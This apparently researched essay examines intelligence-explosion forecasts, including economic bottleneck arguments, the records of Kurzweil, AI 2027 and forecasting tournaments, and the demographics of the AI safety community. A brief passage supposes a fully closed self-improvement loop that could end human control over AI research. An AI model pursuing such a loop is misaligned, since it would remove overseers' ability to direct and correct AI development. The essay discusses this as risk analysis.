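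Jones and Tonetti also consider faster scenarios. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that in the fastest one growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation will come earlier. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a probability of about 60 percent that growth will be well above 10 percent a year, and maybe above 100 percent.

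| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| US economy in recent decades | 2% | 35 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, by 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | at least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| High end of *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* | 100% | 1 year |

These forecasters differ mainly in how quickly they assume AI will take over the tasks that people still do. In the analyst's case, if the automated work takes no time, output equals 1 divided by the share of work left to people. Output doubles when that share falls to a half, and again when it falls to a quarter. To keep growing at 30 percent a year from automation alone, such an economy would have to halve the human share every 2.6 years.

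By the same arithmetic, growth could stay modest for a long time and then accelerate. If AI took over another tenth of the original work every year, output would rise by 11 percent in the first year, 25 percent in the sixth and 100 percent in the ninth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. Ordinary growth today is therefore compatible with explosive growth later, but it is not evidence for it.

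In theory, complementary tasks don't rule out explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth becomes infinite in finite time even though tasks are strongly complementary. Data in this model makes machines better at the tasks they already do, helps them take on new ones, and never wears out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

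*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines the possibility that physical work remains a bottleneck. If computing power is limited, people can keep doing an essential task because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, physical work remains a bottleneck only if machines can't take over at least one essential physical task at any cost. That is a strong assumption about the distant future, but expensive or clumsy robots would be enough to slow change for a decade.

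Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead bases its forecast on the growth of AI cognitive labour, which it estimates at more than twentyfold a year. It concludes that AI could soon contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers. But in the economists' model, cognitive labour is already becoming plentiful, so another twentyfold increase adds little to output if laboratories, factories and regulators can't keep up.

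### Could AI get round the bottlenecks?

The comparison with electricity is weak because an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory, whereas AI could rewrite old software, train staff, prepare applications to regulators and design the robots that do the physical work. People spent part of the forty-year delay working out what to do, and AI might shorten that work considerably.

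AI systems might also trade mostly with one another. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* imagines a person who asks an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. That AI pays a second AI to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth to build a power plant for the mining equipment. Almost none of this activity involves human customers, so slow consumers wouldn't hold it back. But the systems would still have to test the cure on people, connect to power grids and obey the law. The piece predicts very high growth eventually, but doubts that the wider economy will take off this decade.

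Competition could also speed up change. An established company may need years to reorganise, but a new one can organise itself around AI from the start and take the older company's customers. This is most plausible in industries that anyone can enter. Air traffic control is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of an institution stuck with old technology, and a faster rival can't simply open a competing service. Competition can also waste the gains from AI. AI makes lawsuits easier to file, so both sides need more legal work, and society may be no better off.

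Software poses a problem for this reply because the industry is competitive, faces few legal barriers, and has customers who are used to frequent change. If it has made only moderate gains since its programmers adopted AI, hospitals and construction firms will probably take longer to benefit.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against danger. A criminal who uses AI to hack a bank or a virology laboratory doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm. In the analyst's example, making checking ten times as fast raises output 1.8-fold, but making it ten times as slow cuts output by 82 percent.

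Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. A hacker who uses AI in an attack is technically deploying it, but the slow steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's account need cooperation from whole organisations, and an attack needs very little. Narayanan also accepts that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end human control over AI research. Barriers to adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent this, because the company running the loop would be the only adopter.

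### Does the speed matter?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates each claim about self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation into a direction and a speed or scale. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed or scale. These arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than the forecasters expect. He also thinks none of them is conclusive, so sceptics should allow for the possibility that the forecasters are right about the speed.

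This is a fair description of the dispute over economic change, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. It fits less well for superintelligence, where the disagreement is about direction. They consider the idea incoherent as people usually conceive of it. Like Chollet, they think human ability depends mostly on tools and learning, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan thinks people working with AI can stay ahead of AI working alone.

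The speed of the change also affects how people can respond to it. If AI took over an occupation in four years rather than forty, most of its workers would have to find another one instead of staying until they retired, and legislators might not finish rewriting even one law in that time.

Forecasters with very different timelines can still agree on what to do. In November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed the difference wasn't huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

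Noah Smith (2026) argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that steady AI progress would raise most of the same problems as an explosion. He therefore thinks AI safety discussions in San Francisco focus on the wrong question, since almost every one he hears is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Even if rising costs prevented an explosion, AI could still become good enough to displace workers or help terrorists.

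Smith is right that a dangerous ability is dangerous however developers reach it. An intelligence explosion would still add to the danger by leaving less time to find software flaws, test safeguards or notice that a model was behaving badly. It might also remove people from AI research, which is why Narayanan would rather regulate a fully autonomous loop than limit computing power. Such a rule would keep people in charge of the research, but it wouldn't stop them from building a dangerous model.

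## How accurate have Singularity forecasters and their critics been?

For most of AI's history, people who forecast human-level machines predicted dates that were too early, and their critics were right to doubt them. Since about 2022, the errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Forecasters who expected very fast progress have been more accurate than most sceptics, although the dates they predicted have often been too early. Neither side has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions, because none has happened.

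### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. He was right that the Singularity would not come before 2005, but the end of the window may be hard to judge. AI has now proved theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, but people at AI companies still choose what to work on. If AI is still this uneven in 2030, people will disagree about whether Vinge's superhuman intelligence has arrived.

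Kurzweil is easier to score because he published so many predictions with specific dates. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers judge 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Of the judgements made by nine volunteers, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". In a separate group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

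Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50 percent even though its only surprising claim was wrong.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, and volunteers judged about half of them plainly false. He was too optimistic about virtual reality and expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes. He did better on software, including speech recognition and translation apps, though much of it arrived only shortly before his deadline. His best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, once looked extreme and is now close to what many forecasters expect.

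### Do forecasters place AI within their own lifetime?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. If it were true, the predicted dates would be better evidence of the forecasters' hopes than of when AI will arrive. Kurzweil seems to fit, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity.

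Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the dated predictions they collected. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17 percent would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after. The sample is too small to rule out a slight tendency, but it doesn't support a law.

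"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to" (2012) found that forecasters often put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. About a third of the predictions were in that range, as were many older ones that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a spreadsheet column, taking a record of how people had arrived at a prediction to show who was an expert. Kurzweil and Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the data again, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on general AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. Some groups therefore still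 favored that range, but the data no longer supported the claim that expertise made no difference.

Today's best-known forecasters have given up the safety of distant dates. Many of their predictions come due within two or three years.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its 35 predictions for the first three years:

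| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is a good record for such detailed predictions, though the share of fully correct ones fell from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the misses, including when the US would restrict chip exports and when AI would be able to play the board game Diplomacy. Kokotajlo also overestimated AI propaganda. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he never expected every detail to come true, and that the method worked better than he expected.

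This example reflects a selection effect, because people went back to the scenario after it had turned out well and have mostly forgotten similar stories that failed. Kokotajlo's next scenario is a fairer test, since a very large audience read it before anyone knew the outcome.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next eight years 10 percent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent only in 2030. If these events don't happen in 2027, that would count against their forecast but not refute it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland,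 a co-author, says that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the group had predicted.

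AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026. The group had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by then, and one survey showed no increase in the public's attention to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that the scenario predicted its largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

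These grades are useful but less precise than they look. The authors graded their own predictions, and averaging the same predictions differently raised the first grade from 65 to 75 percent. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the grade relies on proxies such as revenue. More importantly, nobody can yet grade the most dramatic part of the scenario, set in 2027, in which AI research speeds itself up until it produces superintelligence.

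Kokotajlo's dates have also moved in both directions. They got later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but it means critics should say which version they are scoring.

### The dispute over the timeline model

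*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and as cheaply. The simplest version extends the trend in METR's time horizon for AI tasks. On its fastest curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

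The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this curve always reaches infinity on the same date, wherever it starts:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

One of the forecasters assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of working time, or about 250 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, which take 29 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would require 46 doublings but take only 45 months. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the forecast by little more than a year, so the forecast depends very little on how good AI is now.

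titotal found other problems too. The historical data consisted of eleven points, and two quite different curves fitted them about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A graph that the authors had shared widely as an illustration of their forecast did not come from the model at all.

Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 reward, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends them in part, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its median was December 2028, while his own was 2030, and in 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

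*AI 2027* correctly predicted fast progress, but the criticism of its curve was also correct, and there is still no good evidence for the curve's shape. In 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months over the long run. At that rate, it would have grown from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about an hour by April 2026, but according to Todd, it had reached three hours by then. That is roughly one doubling every four months, which fits ordinary exponential growth as well as it fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

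### Critics who expected AI to stall

In a 2022 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Models have improved enormously since then. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Anyone who said that machines could not do original research was wrong about mathematics. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof that settled the Millennium Prize problem on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

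Hardly anyone predicted this, even among people who took AI very seriously. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 percent by September.

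Armstrong and Sotala had given a reason for such surprises in 2012. They thought people could often predict progress that takes steady work, such as making chips smaller, but not progress that depends on a new insight. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. If superintelligence also needs a new insight, finding it could take decades, or an AI could find it next year.

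Sceptics have a better record against the industry's boldest promises. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several failed predictions, including that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90 percent of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its low success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of these predictions were early rather than foolish. Claude, for example, now writes most of Anthropic's code. Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen months.

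Sceptics have also done better on the economy than on AI itself. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has not been one. An analysis of an earlier tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, thought the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed that by July.

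The claim that deep learning will hit a wall is hard to score without a date, because its proponents can count any later slowdown as a success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set a better example for sceptics on 1 January 2018, when he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reports on their accuracy.

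### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct comparison of the two sides began with a 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers wanted to know whether debate would bring the groups closer to agreement, and whether the best short-range forecasters would agree on long-range questions.

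According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Months of argument hardly changed this eightfold difference.

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows how unlikely each group had thought the progress that AI went on to make:

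| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given it nearly four times the probability that the other group had. Somebody who trusted the groups equally beforehand should therefore trust the experts' view of AI progress considerably more now. The four results are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

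The experts had no such advantage outside AI, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were further off than superforecasters on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts may be more optimistic about new technology, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

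In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller, more intensive debate. It recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

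The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would eventually do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. So much of the dispute was about how soon such harm might occur.

### What can a record on capabilities show?

Williams thinks people who expect superintelligence soon have predicted AI capabilities better than many of their critics. This is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, but a weaker reason to accept their forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which also depend on how quickly research gets harder and how much each generation of AI improves the next. A person can predict benchmark scores accurately by extending a trend and still be wrong about whether the trend will change.

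The tournament supports this caution. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk, so choosing the best forecasters does not tell us which estimate to believe. The best performers could still share a mistake about the distant future that they get no chance to correct. Armstrong and Sotala stressed that experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. That feedback comes within months for benchmark forecasts but may never come for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

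The same limit makes it hard to say that events have refuted some critics. AI's results in mathematics count heavily against Marcus's forecasts, but much less against Thorstad's and Naam's arguments that improvements would become harder to find. Those arguments allow for spectacular results along the way, though they should lose credibility if progress keeps speeding up without a matching rise in spending.

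Even a clear outcome may be weaker evidence about forecasters' accuracy than people expect. Erdil and Kokotajlo have both forecast the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If their exact figures are 20 and 60 percent, they give the absence of an explosion 80 and 40 percent, so that outcome would favour Erdil by only two to one. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo by three to one. They could learn more, and sooner, by forecasting intermediate steps, such as what METR will find if it measures the pace of progress at Anthropic again next year.

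## Who takes part in the debate on transformative AI?

Most people who work on or write about transformative AI are men with university degrees, and most live in North America or Europe. The same is largely true of AI research as a whole, so comparing them with the general population exaggerates how unusual they are. The communities closest to the Singularity debate are very small compared with the rest of AI research, and some have an even lower proportion of women.

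### The AI workforce

Women hold about 22 percent of AI jobs worldwide and 15 percent of senior executive posts, according to earlier studies cited in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025). About a fifth of software engineers and physicists are also women, so the proportion in AI is similar to that in the fields it recruits from. Figures on ethnicity are less complete and mostly cover the United States. Between 2018 and 2020, fewer than 5 percent of employees at Microsoft, Google and Facebook were Black.

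Abdulsalam and colleagues' own survey, run between November 2023 and March 2024, illustrates how much recruitment affects such numbers. The researchers belong to groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI, and they advertised the survey mainly through these groups and at a conference in New Orleans. Of the 796 people who completed it, only 239 said they were men. The sample is suitable for studying how minorities experience the workplace, but not for estimating who works in AI. The conference's location may also help explain why more than half of those who gave their employer's location worked in North America and only a tenth in Asia.

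### The AI safety community

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimated that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. For comparison, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered a single survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

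The estimate is rough. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic (40 technical safety staff) and Google DeepMind (30) were too low. One reader noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current number of technical researchers might also be 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated. Even then, the field would have only 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

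The field's boundaries are also unclear. The list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which many people would place closer to the AI ethics community. It leaves out academics who work on safety only occasionally, and there seem to be a lot of them. Of 954 papers from 2026 that a language model classified as frontier AI safety research, only 150 were linked to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

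Three government bodies, the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart, employ about 12 percent of the workers in the estimate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together employ about 10 percent, though the readers' objections suggest their true share is higher. Most of the others work at charities, university groups and small companies.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the company's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 55 percent called themselves progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. Eighteen percent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but most respondents had been in the field for less than two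 years.

The sample therefore had about half the share of women found in the AI workforce. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, because AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Women make up a small share of respondents to LessWrong's own surveys, so recruiting there would reach few women even if the field as a whole had more.

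### Effective altruists and rationalists

Of the effective altruists who answered the movement's own survey in 2024, 26 percent were women, a slightly higher share than in the AI workforce. The share of men fell from 76 percent in 2014 to 68 percent in 2018 and has changed little since. Seventy percent of respondents were left of centre and fewer than 5 percent right of centre. Almost 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25.

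About 2,100 people answered the survey, and the organisers suspect that less active members were less likely to respond. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, so the movement's overall gender balance is a poor guide to the balance among members who work on AI. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and found two men for every woman.

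LessWrong's 2024 survey had 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016, and those who still answer are probably among the most committed users. About half lived in the United States. Fifty-eight percent worked in or studied computing, including 15 percent in AI. A third had a master's degree or higher.

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares American adults with readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Half of the readers have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 percent of American adults, and 77 percent have no religion, compared with 27 percent. The author warns that the analysis was quick and relied heavily on AI-written code. Some readers live outside the United States, so the comparison isn't exact.

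| Group | Women | White | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2024 | 55% | 70% | 50 |
| AI workforce worldwide | 22% | no figure | no figure |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 26% | 75% | 32 |
| LessWrong users, 2024 | 12% | 78% | 32 |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | 12% | 87% | 38 |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 10% | no figure | most under 30 |

The figures for white people are only roughly comparable, because the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten surveys count Hispanic white people separately. The American sample also has a higher share of women than the population. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall pattern. Effective altruism is about as male as AI research, and the rationalist community and alignment research seem considerably more male.

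The AI ethics community is harder to survey because it has no single forum or movement behind it. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists, journalists and activists, and some would not use the label. Many of its best-known members are women, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Emily Bender and Kate Crawford. Gebru co-founded Black in AI, one of the groups behind Abdulsalam and colleagues' survey. But in both AI ethics and AI safety, famous members are a poor guide to the make-up of the whole community.

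### Are more women entering AI safety?

The best recent data on newcomers come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and MATS (2026) made about 120 offers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants to four programmes, and of those who met the mentors' standard:

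| Programme | Applicants with known gender | Women among applicants | Women among those who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 21% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 28% |

The rise among applicants is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may look steadier than it was. Earlier figures from the programme imply that women were about 18 percent of applicants in winter 2023–24 and 28 percent in summer 2024, so the series in the table starts from a dip. The data don't show whether MATS attracted more women or more women became interested in AI safety generally.

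There is no clear rise among those who met the standard. Only 47 to 107 people met it each time, so random variation could easily hide a real increase of seven percentage points. In summer 2026, 7.0 percent of women and 8.3 percent of men met the standard, a difference that chance could explain.

In winter 2023–24, the programme had four men for every woman among its trainees and twelve among its mentors. If these trainees stay in the field, the field will become less male than AE Studio's sample, but senior positions will take longer to change.

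Many trainees enter without a doctorate. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of earlier participants, reports that the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40 percent, a master's for 40 percent and a PhD for 20 percent. This is one of the more distinctive features of AI safety, since people in most sciences rarely lead research without a PhD.

### Who speaks about AI in the news?

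O'Donovan and colleagues describe the public debate on AI as "dominated by a few powerful voices". Studies of news coverage support this claim, at least as it applies to people from the technology industry. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked for commercial technology companies. Of all the people mentioned, 61 percent worked for such companies and 3.5 percent for civil society organisations.

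The newspaper also tended to describe the two groups differently. It called people from the industry "AI experts" in some articles and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" in another. But Barakat gives no sample size, and much AI news is about what companies have done, which is hard to report without quoting them. A similar count for news about medicines or cars would show whether AI reporting relies on industry sources more than other business reporting.

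Simon Fraser University's *Taboada speaks with the Guardian AI* reports an analysis of global online news in 2023, in which articles about AI mentioned OpenAI executive Sam Altman twice as often as 42 women from *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI combined, or about 84 times as often as the average woman in that group. The analysis doesn't compare Altman with the men on the list, most of whom probably also had far fewer mentions, so it is better evidence of Altman's fame than of bias against women. OpenAI's board also dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within days, which was a major news story.

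Spanish newspapers provide better evidence on gender. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, found that women made up 27 percent of the 529 people used as sources in 311 articles from *El País* and *El Mundo* in the first half of 2025. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* had found 24 percent in a much larger sample. The two studies covered different sets of newspapers, so the small rise may not reflect a real change. AI coverage in four Chilean newspapers from 2020 to 2025 mentioned men 2.4 times as often as women, so women received 29 percent of these mentions.

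These figures are close to those for news in general. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* (2025) reports that women were 29 percent of the sources in stories by women and 24 percent in stories by men. Reporters' gender may matter in AI coverage too, since men wrote almost four times as many of the articles in *El País* and *El Mundo* as women.

Science reporting can come closer to gender balance. In *New Research Shows Men Still Outnumber Women as Experts in Science News*, Clark and McKinnon found that women made up 45 percent of the people quoted in Australian science news from 2018 to 2022. But science news includes health, where women hold 78 percent of Australian jobs, so that figure would be hard to match in AI coverage.

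Journalists can also choose sources fairly and still quote very few women. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) found that women made up 6 percent of the AI scholars sampled and received 6.7 percent of the news mentions. That is slightly more than their share of the sample, so the shortage of women began among the prominent scholars reporters could choose from.

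### Hearings, open letters and books

The best-known US Senate hearings on AI drew on a narrow range of people. In May 2023, senators questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. In July, they heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A closed Senate forum that September was broader. It included trade union leaders and civil rights advocates, though guests such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg got most of the attention. These events are famous because of who attended, so they are not a fair sample of all the witnesses who speak to legislatures about AI.

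The organisers of an open letter partly determine who signs it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, as did tens of thousands of members of the public. Anyone could add a name online, and some of the early signatures were fake. The list is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers as a group believe, though it does show how far the letter spread.

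Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The center sought signatures from academics, executives and other notable figures. Those who signed included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. The call drew a more varied group of signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The leading technical signatories were much the same as in 2023, but the political and cultural figures were mostly new.

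Nearly all the best-known books and scenarios about superintelligence are by men. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Russell wrote influential books, as did Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *AI 2027* has five authors, all men. Most prominent critics of an intelligence explosion are also men, including Thorstad, Chollet, Walsh, Naam, Narayanan and Kapoor. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of transformative AI have been widely influential, is one exception.

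Books about AI's present harms and the power of AI companies have more female authors. These books include Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and *The AI Con* by Bender and Alex Hanna. Judging by these well-known titles, gender has more to do with which question authors write about than with whether they believe in an intelligence explosion.

### Missing professions and countries

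People in most occupations hardly take part in the debate, even though it concerns the future of their work. Of the 267 people who gave their field in LessWrong's 2024 survey, 154 were in computing, seven in medicine and seven in law. Some alignment researchers have asked for more psychologists, lawyers and sociologists to join their field. Forecasts mention teachers, nurses and builders mainly as people whose jobs AI might change.

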